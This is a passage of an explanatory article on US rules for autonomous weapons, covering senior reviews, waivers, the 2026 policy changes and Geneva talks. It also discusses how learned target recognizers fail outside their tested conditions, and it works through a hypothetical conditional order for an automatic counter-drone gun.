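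A "specific group" means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too broad, so if a learned recognizer searches a valley for any tank of a certain model and the weapon fires at what it finds, the weapon is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes an unclear case under the definition. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that its aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether an operator selected those targets.

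### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories need approval at two reviews, each by three senior officials. The first comes before formal development and the second before fielding, which is use by forces outside tests and exercises. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

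Before development, the officials mainly examine the weapon's design and the plan for testing it. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is the directive's central standard, and must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, the officials check that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it, and that someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, input data and use.

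The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, so under its text the officials could approve a fully autonomous offensive weapon. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that American forces are not currently authorized to deploy such weapons. It found no report that they have done so, but also no official statement ruling it out.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operational environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much from those the officials approved that their approval no longer covers it. For a learned recognizer, this comes close to a government rule that it be used only in the conditions for which it was validated. If the officials had approved a recognizer for use over desert, a version intended for European farmland might have to go back to them. But the difference has to be substantial, so a programme office that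 wants to avoid another review has a reason to call it minor.

The directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data to correct unintended behaviour. It also requires tests to confirm that later changes haven't weakened critical safety features. A team that retrained its recognizer every week to keep up with enemy decoys would find it hard to meet both requirements properly.

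### Weapons exempt from the senior review

The exemptions depend on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon.

| Weapon and intended use | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no mode intended for autonomous use | No |
| Autonomous, under an operator's supervision, defending a base with people on it or a ship or vehicle with people aboard against a time-critical or saturation attack | No, if it engages only materiel |
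| Autonomous, under an operator's supervision, defending deployed drones or other uncrewed craft | No, if it engages only materiel |
| Autonomous, but using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) | No, if it engages only materiel |
| Any other autonomous weapon, such as a drone that hunts for tanks | Yes, before development and before fielding |

The second row covers Aegis when a ship uses it to defend itself and Patriot when a battery protects an airbase. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and the usual acquisition approvals, and the Pentagon must document why the exemption applies.

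"Materiel" broadly means military equipment, and the directive doesn't say whether that includes aircraft with pilots inside. If crewed aircraft fall outside the exemption, a weapon intended to fire at them automatically would need the senior review. This may matter little for Patriot, because the Army's 2020 manual already forbids automatic engagement of aircraft, but it matters more for Aegis, whose crews write their own criteria.

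The case for exempting local defence is that a crew under missile attack has little time and is there to supervise. But the exemption depends on the weapon's role, regardless of its record. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft while defending against missiles, the kind of role the exemption covers.

The directive excludes mines altogether, so the Army's approval table and the December 2025 landmine policy have to control them instead.

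### Limits on time, area and surroundings

One clause in the directive resembles the conditional rule for a learned recognizer. Testing, training and doctrine must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that match what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

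Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to attack radar vehicles inside a square 10 kilometres on each side, for no more than 40 minutes. The drone's software can check both limits using its clock and navigation receiver. When the 40 minutes run out or the drone reaches the edge of the square, it must stop the attack or request instructions from the operator. If jamming has cut the radio link, it must stop the attack.

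The commander may also want the drone to attack only in clear air, because its testers never flew it in dust. The clause covers this too, as an environmental constraint. But the drone can apply this limit only if someone has defined "clear air" as a measurable quantity and given the drone a way to measure it. Otherwise it may fly into a dust cloud and keep attacking.

The clause ties these limits to what the commander and operator intend, which may differ from what the testers found. A commander who doesn't know that the recognizer is untested in dust has no reason to limit its use there. Other parts of the directive address this gap by requiring the services to train commanders and operators to understand a weapon's limitations, and combatant commanders to use it consistently with its design, testing and approval. Such an arrangement can fail, as it did when the Army left Patriot's known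 classification errors out of crew training before 2003.

A weapon that reaches one of its limits must request input from the operator, who may be a lieutenant at a console. Unlike the conditional rule, the clause doesn't require the operator to consult anyone more senior. A military service could add that requirement to its own procedures without changing the directive.

The senior officials must check the design against this clause before development. The checklist for the second review doesn't repeat the clause, but later testing still has to support it because it is part of the directive's general policy. That policy also covers weapons exempt from the senior review.

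### Who may set the mode afterwards

The directive does restrict automatic fire in the field by requiring combatant commanders to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval through the senior review. Even a four-star commander needs that approval before changing a setting to make a semi-autonomous drone find and attack tanks automatically.

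Outside the exemptions, senior officials decide whether a force may have an automatic mode, which partly supports the common belief that senior people control automatic fire. But they approve a type of weapon and its intended uses, usually without knowing which unit will use it or when.

Once officials have approved a weapon, the directive doesn't give any particular echelon the authority to choose its operating mode. It generally refers to "commanders and operators" and requires them to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. It also requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate the weapon's functions, but it doesn't require a senior officer's permission each time. The Army can therefore leave the choice to a unit's standing procedure, and the Navy to a ship's captain.

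For some weapons, this division between Washington and the field depends almost entirely on rules. According to Just Security, these weapons can already operate with full autonomy, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous in use. Its examples include the Altius drones made by the American defence company Anduril, which has marketed them as needing only an operator who supervises and can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must still decide whether to engage each target.

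The first exemption covers weapons without any mode "intended" to be autonomous. A drone capable of choosing its own targets might therefore avoid the senior review if the Pentagon doesn't intend to use it that way. If a commander later wanted to let the drone choose its targets, the main barrier would be the rule requiring specific approval.

### Waivers and notice to Congress

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. A waiver can remove the senior review and its checklists, but the directive's general requirements for testing and human judgement still apply.

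*Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing such a waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, although the Secretary may add a classified annex.

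The committees can't use the notice to block a waiver, and forces might use the weapon for almost a month before the committees learn of it. But members would have an official explanation that they could challenge at a hearing or when they next vote on the weapon's funding.

The requirement also applies to any successor to the directive, but a new directive could make it less useful by exempting more weapons from the senior review. Those weapons wouldn't need waivers, so Congress would receive no notices about them. Separate reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons might reveal some of these weapons. The same section expands those reports to cover legal reviews.

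### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a critical notice from a privacy group, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September.

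The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without making it public. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to who approves what.

The memorandum outlines the revision only in general terms. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This could mean that the revision should protect commanders' freedom to choose a weapon's mode, but the White House may have been thinking mainly of suppliers. Elsewhere the memorandum aims to prevent any company from disabling an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially changing it without the government's approval. In February the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had been in a dispute over issues including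 the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

The White House wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires rigorous testing. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", which a validated envelope records. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. If a revised directive required evidence of both, commanders would know more than they do under the present one about what happens when a recognizer operates outside its envelope.

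The memorandum also gave the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Good methods would make it easier to define an operating envelope, but they wouldn't determine who may let a unit operate outside it.

### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of weapons and other equipment for stopping drones. He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

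*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a St Kitts Nevis Observer article that appears to reprint the Pentagon's announcement, lists the main rules. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and use relevant existing approvals and test data. They must use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need.

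According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, an official who refuses a request must now send a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones. If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected copy of the memorandum, dated 5 November, tells officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction".

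The reviewers keep their formal authority but are less free in practice to refuse. Commanders who ask for a weapon are more likely to get it, while the task force and the Secretary's office gain influence over disputed cases. Published accounts don't mention a signed explanation for approvals, so a cautious reviewer now has a reason to approve a doubtful request.

It is reasonable to count delay as a risk, because a base that waits months for a defence may be attacked in the meantime. It is also wasteful for each service to repeat a safety review of the same equipment.

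The memorandum doesn't change the rules on operational use. A crew that receives a counter-drone weapon sooner doesn't gain the right to use it in automatic mode. The Army's 2020 manual allowed only manual engagement of drones. Commanders in the United States had already received wider discretion under guidance signed in December 2025. The Department of War's fact sheet on that guidance, *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, says that commanders on the ground may defend military airspace against all types of drone threat. The guidance concerns the decision to act against a drone, which is separate from the authority to choose a weapon's operating mode.

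The memorandum may affect testing more than command. A supervised automatic gun that protects a staffed base from drones would often fall under the directive's exemption for local defence, so it wouldn't need the senior review. Much of the remaining scrutiny would come from the safety and legal reviews, which are among those the memorandum speeds up.

Conditional approvals could still help keep such a gun within the conditions for which it has been validated. Suppose testers have tried its recognizer only by day, over open ground and against one type of drone. An official could approve the gun for six months under those conditions while the testers work on night use. The approval would expire after six months even if nobody was monitoring the recognizer's performance.

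The rule on sharing test results could weaken this protection. ExecutiveGov reports that officials must use existing approvals and test results to speed up decisions for commanders who face "the same threat". But a recognizer may perform very differently when the same drone flies over snow in Alaska instead of sand in Arizona. A service may repeat a safety review if a material change creates a new risk, but someone would have to realize that snow counts as such a change and justify the delay for testing.

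### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

International negotiations haven't produced a binding rule on lethal autonomous weapons. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on these weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

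Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a new measure.

The American directive allows senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets and uses lethal force, although it doesn't qualify for the exemptions that cover only materiel. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty under which no official could approve such a weapon. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people or are unpredictable, and restrict the rest.

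A ban on "unpredictable" weapons would also have to define the word, because a recognizer may be predictable over desert at midday but not over a town at dusk. The experts could address this by requiring states to use such weapons only in conditions where tests have shown acceptable results. Published accounts of the conference don't mention such a rule, or any rule about which commander may order automatic mode.

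### Firmer limits or commanders' discretion

Supporters of firmer limits can point out that the American system depends heavily on judgement. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal definition. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the United States told the UN that this was deliberate, because the right level varies with the circumstances. Without a definition, it is hard to show that a commander has broken the rule. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, and a president can order the directive rewritten. A commander under attack has strong reason to stretch a vague limit and little time to consider whether that is wise.

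One argument for leaving more decisions to commanders is that officials in Washington can't foresee every fight, and drones and the methods for defeating them change quickly. Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which partly reflects this view, is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the officials setting it up want combatant commanders to choose their own mix of autonomous systems, because the Pacific and Europe may need different ones. These officials are discussing which weapons a commander gets, but a similar argument applies to how a commander uses them.

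A commander in the field usually knows more than officials in Washington about the enemy, the urgency of the attack and what is at stake. But the commander can't know from local experience how often a recognizer makes mistakes in dust if nobody has tested it in those conditions. It therefore makes sense for the Pentagon to set firm limits based on test results, and for commanders to decide within those limits whether automatic fire is worth the risk.

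Staying within the tested limits can also be dangerous. Suppose a large drone attack reaches a base at dusk, when the light is below the levels used in the tests. The crew can't engage every drone by hand, and nobody knows the recognizer's error rate in that light. The directive requires the combatant commander to use the weapon consistently with its testing, but provides no quick way to authorize an exception. The deputy secretary's waiver covers only the senior review, and the attack would probably be over before anyone could obtain one. A service that wanted to allow exceptions would have to decide beforehand which officer could authorize them and whether that officer would be at the base.

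## Whether a recognizer's limits can be stated and observed

The Royal Air Force has already had to decide where a missile may pick its own targets. Brimstone, an anti-tank missile made by the European company MBDA and carried by fast jets, entered service in 2005. Its designers meant it to attack the columns of Soviet tanks that NATO expected to face in the Cold War. They gave it a small radar so that it could find armoured vehicles without anyone pointing a laser at each one.

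In this mode the crew chooses the strip of ground the missile searches, but not which vehicle it hits. A briefing to the Precision Strike Association (2006) lists settings including the target's position, the points where the search starts and stops, and when the missile should destroy itself. Within that strip, the seeker detects and classifies vehicles on its own.

### Brimstone in Afghanistan and Libya

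Two trade publications report that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow this mode. According to Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, the rules required a person to watch each engagement until impact, because a school bus full of children looks much the same on radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents. FlightGlobal reported in 2011 that the radar seeker was "incompatible with the rules of engagement". The manufacturer's sales material is consistent with these reports, as MBDA (2018) advertised a way to keep an operator involved "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". Neither publication quotes the rules, and *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, notes that Britain keeps them confidential. The claim is well supported, but outsiders can't check it against the rules themselves.

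In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a laser seeker, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. Someone in the aircraft or on the ground picks out the target by eye and keeps a laser on it, and the missile homes on the reflected light. The missile therefore no longer has to distinguish a pickup truck from a bus. FlightGlobal dates the new version's first combat use to Afghanistan in 2008.

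The missile kept its radar, and MBDA (2023) lists three modes: laser alone for stationary targets that the radar can barely detect, laser and radar together for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and radar alone for attacking several targets at once. Commanders could therefore forbid the radar-only mode and still use the weapon.

British Tornado crews used Brimstone's radar mode in Libya in 2011, firing about two dozen missiles at a large concentration of government armoured vehicles that NATO had found near Sebha. An official summary quoted by Defense Media Network describes this as the first such salvo in combat and says seven or eight vehicles were seen burning. Brimstone reportedly had a 98% success rate in Libya, but many of those missiles were guided by laser, so the figure is poor evidence of how well the radar selects targets.

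In a 2011 doctrine note quoted by Article 36, the Ministry of Defence cited data from Brimstone and judged some autonomous operation "probably achievable now" where targets are easy to distinguish and there is little clutter. It expected this to be of little help in cities or along busy coasts. Article 36 objects that the note gave no guidance on how to define the target's features or the surroundings. Without that guidance, "low clutter" is as vague as "clear weather" for anyone writing an order.

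### Standard and extended conditions

Researchers who build target recognizers usually group operating conditions into sensor, target and environment. Sensor conditions include radar frequency and viewing angle. Target conditions include the target's model, any added equipment and the direction its turret points. Environmental conditions include trees, buildings and the type of ground. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) adds deliberate interference, such as jamming.

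Much of this scheme comes from MSTAR, an American military research programme of the 1990s. The programme produced a public set of synthetic aperture radar images of ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank. This type of radar combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a detailed picture of the ground.

Researchers who use MSTAR distinguish standard from extended operating conditions. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) defines a standard test as one in which the test vehicles have the same serial numbers and equipment as the training vehicles, and only the viewing angle differs slightly. The network trains on images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17° and is tested on new images taken at 15°. In an extended test, the conditions differ substantially from those in training. *Collaborative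 Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes versions in which the test images are taken at 30° or 45°, or show a different variant of the vehicle.

Modern networks get about 99% of the standard test right. This figure describes performance two degrees away from the training images, over similar grass.

### Project Maven in snow

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, gave the public a rough idea of how much worse a recognizer can do in the field. Its software marks objects in drone video and satellite pictures for people to review. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* repeats the figures but doesn't give the number of test images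 or the depth of the snow, so nobody could use the figures to set a limit in an order.

The snow figure also describes a recognizer that its developers were changing. In an interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, said that the early software had not been adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. American staff gathered new images and had companies retrain the software overnight. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, mentions a similar drop from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The review also says that Maven had trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

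Recognizers on drones have not done much better more recently. Manson says automatic target recognition on the drones she investigated "has not been successful", although the software could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. She attributes part of the problem to software arriving late and the difficulty of fitting it to many types of drone, so poor recognition isn't the only cause.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

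A controlled experiment can isolate the condition that caused a drop in performance. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at China's National University of Defense Technology used a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle at four depression angles, in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. They then trained recognizers on some conditions and tested them on others. These are the results for SARATR-X, a network already trained on a large collection of radar images.

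| Test | Training images | Test images | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A random 70% from all conditions | The other 30% | 96.4% |
| New radar band | X band | Ku band | 89.2% |
| New depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 39.9% |
| New side of the vehicle | One 60° sector | The other 300° | 26.4% |
| New scenes | Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 19.5% |

SARATR-X had the best standard score of the ten methods tested, but it failed on more than 80% of the vehicles when the surroundings changed. The highest score any of the ten reached in new scenes was only 33.6%, while guessing would give 2.5%.

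The standard score is probably too high, because pictures of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. The scores for new scenes are complicated by a smaller training set, which had fewer than a third as many images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports a check on this effect. A network trained on the same two simple scenes scored 96.8% on other images from those scenes and 22.8% on the new ones, so it had enough images to learn the simple scenes, but what it learned didn't carry over.

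Shaya also found that this happened partly because the network relied on the ground around the vehicle, which differed enough between vehicle types to serve as a clue. When the middle of every MSTAR image, including the vehicle, was blanked out in both training and testing, the network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the Chinese images, it scored 63.3% without the vehicle in the standard test. In the new scenes, the ground was misleading, and the score rose from 22.8% to 30.8% when the network saw only the vehicle.

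The network appears to recognize vehicles and nearly always names them correctly in the trials, but it has also learned features of the trial ground. A commander who read only the standard score would not know this.

These public experiments used civilian vehicles and old military ones, and a defence company with better data may get better results. Shaya also worked alone and used mainly one type of network. But the main finding agrees with the Chinese team's results for a change of scene, and with what Maven's users saw when they moved it from desert to jungle.

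### Limits that a commander can read off

An order can easily name a place, an hour or a declared zone, and a crew can check whether it is inside those limits with a map, a clock or a published notice. The Brimstone missile's search strip is one such limit. In The Telegraph's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, air power analyst Justin Bronk said that the original Brimstone, which experts believe Britain has sent to Ukraine, hunts for vehicles within a grid that its operators assign.

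An order can also limit the depression angle, because the angle follows from height and distance. An aircraft at 3,000 metres sees a vehicle at 15° when it is about 11.2 kilometres away along the ground, and at 30° when it is about 5.2 kilometres away. If testers had validated a recognizer only near 15°, an order could state the permitted distance for each height. An order can't control which side of the vehicle faces the radar, because the enemy's driver can change it by turning, so developers should train and test the recognizer from every side.

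A geographic limit is easy to state, but it is a proxy for the conditions in which the recognizer will operate. The same area can be covered in sand in October and snow in January. A commander can also clear the area, which may help more than improving the recognizer. Manson describes American planners considering a section of sea that civilian ships have had time to leave. Software there would only need to detect a ship, not identify it. The plan would depend on civilian ships having left and American ships staying out.

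### Limits that somebody has to measure

Haze, clutter and wear in the sensor can all reduce a recognizer's accuracy, but a map or a clock won't reveal them.

Haze is the easiest condition to specify in an order. The order can state a visibility distance, provided the crew can measure visibility towards the target. Such a limit suits only some sensors. Brimstone's radar works at a frequency that rain, fog, smoke and dust hardly affect, so a visibility limit copied from a camera-guided weapon would restrict it unnecessarily.

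Clutter has no such ready-made scale. Liu and colleagues sorted their scenes into simple and complex, which is good enough for an experiment, but an officer would have to decide whether a farmyard with two barns is simple or complex. Testers could instead count the vehicle-sized objects per square kilometre and report error rates at different counts. An order could then set a maximum count, provided someone counts the objects shortly before the attack. This count would still miss the problem Shaya found, in which the texture of empty ground causes the network to make errors.

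A crew may not notice that a lens has been scratched or a radar has lost power, but it can check for such wear by pointing the sensor at an object whose appearance it already knows. Liu and colleagues similarly set out metal reflectors to measure their radar's resolution. An order could require a successful check within the past 12 hours instead of listing the wear itself as a condition.

### Changes that nobody at the site can see

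An enemy may build a new decoy or field a vehicle that has unfamiliar armour or was absent from the training data. The crew has no instrument that detects these changes. Even a soldier who sees the vehicle clearly doesn't know whether the developers had pictures of it.

Shaya tested a milder version, in which the network trained on images of all forty vehicle types, taken from 15° and 60°, but saw no 60° images of ten types. The test images were all taken from 60°. The network correctly identified only 9.0% of the images of those ten types and labeled 89.5% as one of the other thirty. The same network did better on average, at 22.4%, when it trained without 60° images of any type. When only thirty types had 60° training images, it had apparently learned to treat a steep view as a sign that the vehicle was one of the thirty.

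The network scored 68.6% on those thirty, so a user who tried it on familiar vehicles would have thought it coped fairly well with steep angles. The missing pictures made it worse at the vehicles the user hadn't thought to try.

An order can't name a decoy that nobody has discovered, but it can set an expiry date, so that someone has to ask again whether the enemy has changed anything. It can also end the permission when intelligence staff report a new decoy. For vehicles, the order could refer to a list of the types and viewing angles that the testers covered. The crew could check that list against the vehicles intelligence staff expect in the area, but not against vehicles that are still out of sight.

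A missile's upgrades may not show on the outside. Janes (2021) reports, for example, that the newest Brimstone kept its predecessor's airframe and seeker but gained a new autopilot. A software update is just as invisible, but it is much easier to specify in an order because software has a version number. If the order permits only the tested version, a retrained recognizer is not permitted until someone tests it and issues a new order. The crew must be able to see the version number, and the supplier must change it whenever the software changes.

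| Condition | How the crew could know | Whether an order could name it |
|---|---|---|
| Place, hour, declared airspace | Map, clock, published notice | Yes |
| Depression angle | Height and distance | Yes |
| Haze | Visibility measured towards the target | Yes, with a distance |
| Clutter | A recent count or a score from software | Only after testers define a scale |
| Sensor wear | A check against a known object | Yes, as a check with a time limit |
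| New decoy | It couldn't, until someone finds out | No, but the permission can expire |
| Vehicle absent from the training data | Only with a list of what the data cover | Partly, through that list |
| Software update | Version number | Yes |

### Software that flags unfamiliar inputs

Engineers have tried to fill the gap with out-of-distribution detection, which is software that recognizes when an input is unlike the training data. In principle, it could withdraw permission for a single shot when an unfamiliar vehicle appears, even if no one had anticipated that vehicle.

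The usual method gives each image a score for how familiar it looks and compares the score with a threshold. As *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sets out the rule, an image counts as familiar if

*score ≥ threshold*

and as unfamiliar otherwise. A weapon could refer unfamiliar images to its operator.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, with most of the familiar vehicles scoring between 50 and 95 and most of the unfamiliar ones between 10 and 60. With a threshold of 50, the software flags most of the unfamiliar vehicles but passes those that score between 50 and 60 as familiar. Raising the threshold to 60 flags these too, but it also sends the operator every familiar vehicle that scores in that range. *ASAT* (2025) makes the general point that the overlap between the two sets of scores governs this trade-off. Because moving the threshold only exchanges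 one type of mistake for the other, a better score is needed to reduce the overlap.

Recent results are good by laboratory standards. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) compared three methods on small photographs. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, the best method wrongly flagged 7.6% of familiar images when the unfamiliar ones showed house numbers and 21.8% when they showed textures. At the 21.8% rate, an operator would receive about 218 needless referrals for every 1,000 familiar vehicles, too many to review in a mass attack, and 5% of unfamiliar vehicles would still go unflagged.

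Telling house numbers from photographs of other things is also far easier than telling one armoured vehicle from another. And the researchers chose the threshold by looking at how the unfamiliar test images scored, which a unit can't do for an enemy's next decoy because it has no pictures of it.

This difficulty isn't just a matter of weak software. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the best possible score is a ratio:

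*how likely the image is among unfamiliar inputs ÷ how likely it is among familiar inputs*

An image with a high ratio should be flagged, because this ratio rises with unfamiliarity, whereas the score above falls. No other score catches more unfamiliar images for the same number of false alarms. But calculating the ratio requires knowing what the unfamiliar images look like. Researchers can collect examples for a laboratory test, while an enemy has a strong incentive to withhold them.

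Some errors get past any flagging threshold that a crew could tolerate. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that networks can make overconfident predictions on inputs unlike their training data. If the flagging software bases its score on the network's confidence, it will score a confident mistake as familiar. Decoys are meant to resemble real tanks, so a better decoy is likely to score as more familiar.

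Shaya describes the wrong names in the angle experiment as confident identifications too. That goes a little beyond the published results, which report the names the network chose but not its confidence in them. The network could not answer "unknown", so it had to give one of the forty names. Flagging software might have caught some of these errors, but nobody tried it in that experiment.

Shaya proposes a simpler safeguard that uses the known viewing angle instead of a score. The software would look up the nearest angle at which it has pictures of each candidate vehicle, and refer the image to an analyst if that angle is too far from the viewing angle. This is attractive because it doesn't require a better network, but it is hard to decide which vehicles are candidates. If the software checks only the type that the network chose, it will usually find plenty of pictures from the right angle,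 because the network tends to choose well-covered types. If it checks all forty types, it will refer every image from the angle at which ten of them lack pictures. It would then be sensible to forbid automatic mode at that angle until the developers had the missing pictures.

### A written boundary and a sampled one

The invented Aegis statement has a written minimum speed of 240 metres per second, so anyone who reads it can tell that it excludes a track at 239, but testers can find a learned recognizer's boundary only by trying examples.

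If testers run a recognizer on 300 independent images taken under one set of conditions and see no errors, they can be 95% confident that its true error rate under those conditions is below about 1%. A recognizer with a 1% error rate would classify all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the 300 images show one tank from slightly different directions, they aren't independent and the evidence is much weaker.

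The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Forty vehicles, five scenes, four depression angles and two radar bands make 1,600, and testing each combination with and without snow would double that to 3,200. The Chinese dataset covers at most 976 of the 1,600, because the team flew only one band over the city and placed only 11 vehicle types in the woodland and on the bare soil. The project took nearly two years, and most of its flights took place at night, without rain and in light wind.

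American researchers Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) anticipated this problem in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, warning that a recognizer that compares targets with measured examples is limited to the situations in its reference data. They preferred software that predicts a vehicle's radar image from a model, which engineers can adjust to a new situation without retraining. Simulated images might also help fill gaps for learned recognizers, although Shaya cautions that they still differ from real ones.

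An armed force can restrict a recognizer to the conditions its testers covered, but someone has to decide how far from those conditions a good result still holds. On MSTAR, networks score about 99% when the test angle is 2° from the training angle. In Shaya's experiment on the Chinese images, a network trained at only one angle averaged between 83% and 89% at that angle, but 57% when tested 15° away. The vehicles and the amount of training data differ, so the MSTAR and Chinese results aren't directly comparable, but accuracy must fall somewhere within those 15 degrees. The Chinese images come only in steps of 15°, so they can't show where. Until someone tests the angles in between, a cautious order would allow automatic mode only within a degree or two of an angle at which the recognizer has passed.

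## A conditional permission worked through with numbers

In this hypothetical example, a battery guards an airbase with an automatic gun for shooting down small drones. A learned recognizer uses pictures from the gun's camera to distinguish hostile drones from birds, light aircraft and the base's own drones. Testers have tried the recognizer by day, in clear air, over snow-free ground and against six types of drone. The brigade commander is willing to let the battery use automatic mode within those limits.

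The battery and gun are imaginary, and all figures in the order and the calculations that follow are illustrative. The U.S. Army's 2020 manual allows crews to engage drones only in manual mode, so it would prohibit this order.

### A sample order

| Item | Order |
|---|---|
| Mode authority | The brigade commander withholds automatic mode, except as stated below |
| Standing permission | The battery commander may order automatic mode while all six conditions hold |
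| Condition 1: light | From 30 minutes after sunrise to 30 minutes before sunset |
| Condition 2: visibility | At least 5 km, measured towards the defended sector |
| Condition 3: ground | No snow in the camera's view |
| Condition 4: area | Bearings 040° to 110°, range under 3 km, in airspace closed to civil and crewed friendly aircraft |
| Condition 5: recognizer | Version 4.2, with a successful check against a known object in the past 12 hours |
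| Condition 6: threat | No report of a drone or decoy that is missing from the testers' list |
| Who judges | The duty officer in the control station checks and records all six conditions every hour |
| Expiry | The permission ends one hour after the last complete check, and the whole order ends after seven days |
| Outside the conditions | The base defence commander may permit automatic mode for up to 20 minutes, if the attack is too large for semi-automatic mode |
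| Lost communications | The standing permission continues for at most 12 hours, with hourly checks. If the battery can't reach the base defence commander, nobody may permit automatic mode outside the conditions |
| Fallback | Semi-automatic mode. Anyone in the control station may order it, but only the battery commander may order a return to automatic |

The duty officer reports facts, and the battery commander decides whether to use the permission. A lieutenant with a visibility meter can report the facts well but may lack the experience to make that decision.

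The exception for large attacks is the hardest item to write. Suppose that at dusk twelve drones will reach the base within three minutes, and the crew needs 20 seconds to order each shot. The crew can engage nine, and three get through. Four of the base's own drones are also in the air. If the recognizer mistakes 5% of friendly drones for hostile ones in poor light, automatic mode would destroy a friendly drone in about one attack in five. The base defence commander might well accept that risk to stop three hostile drones, but would probably refuse if one of the four friendly aircraft could be a helicopter with people aboard.

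A real commander wouldn't know the 5% figure, because the testers never measured an error rate at dusk. The same poor light might also stop the recognizer from finding the three hostile drones. The order gives this decision to someone on the base because that person knows what the drones could hit and can answer quickly. It also limits the exception to 20 minutes, so a decision made under attack doesn't become the normal setting for the night.

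### What the check is worth

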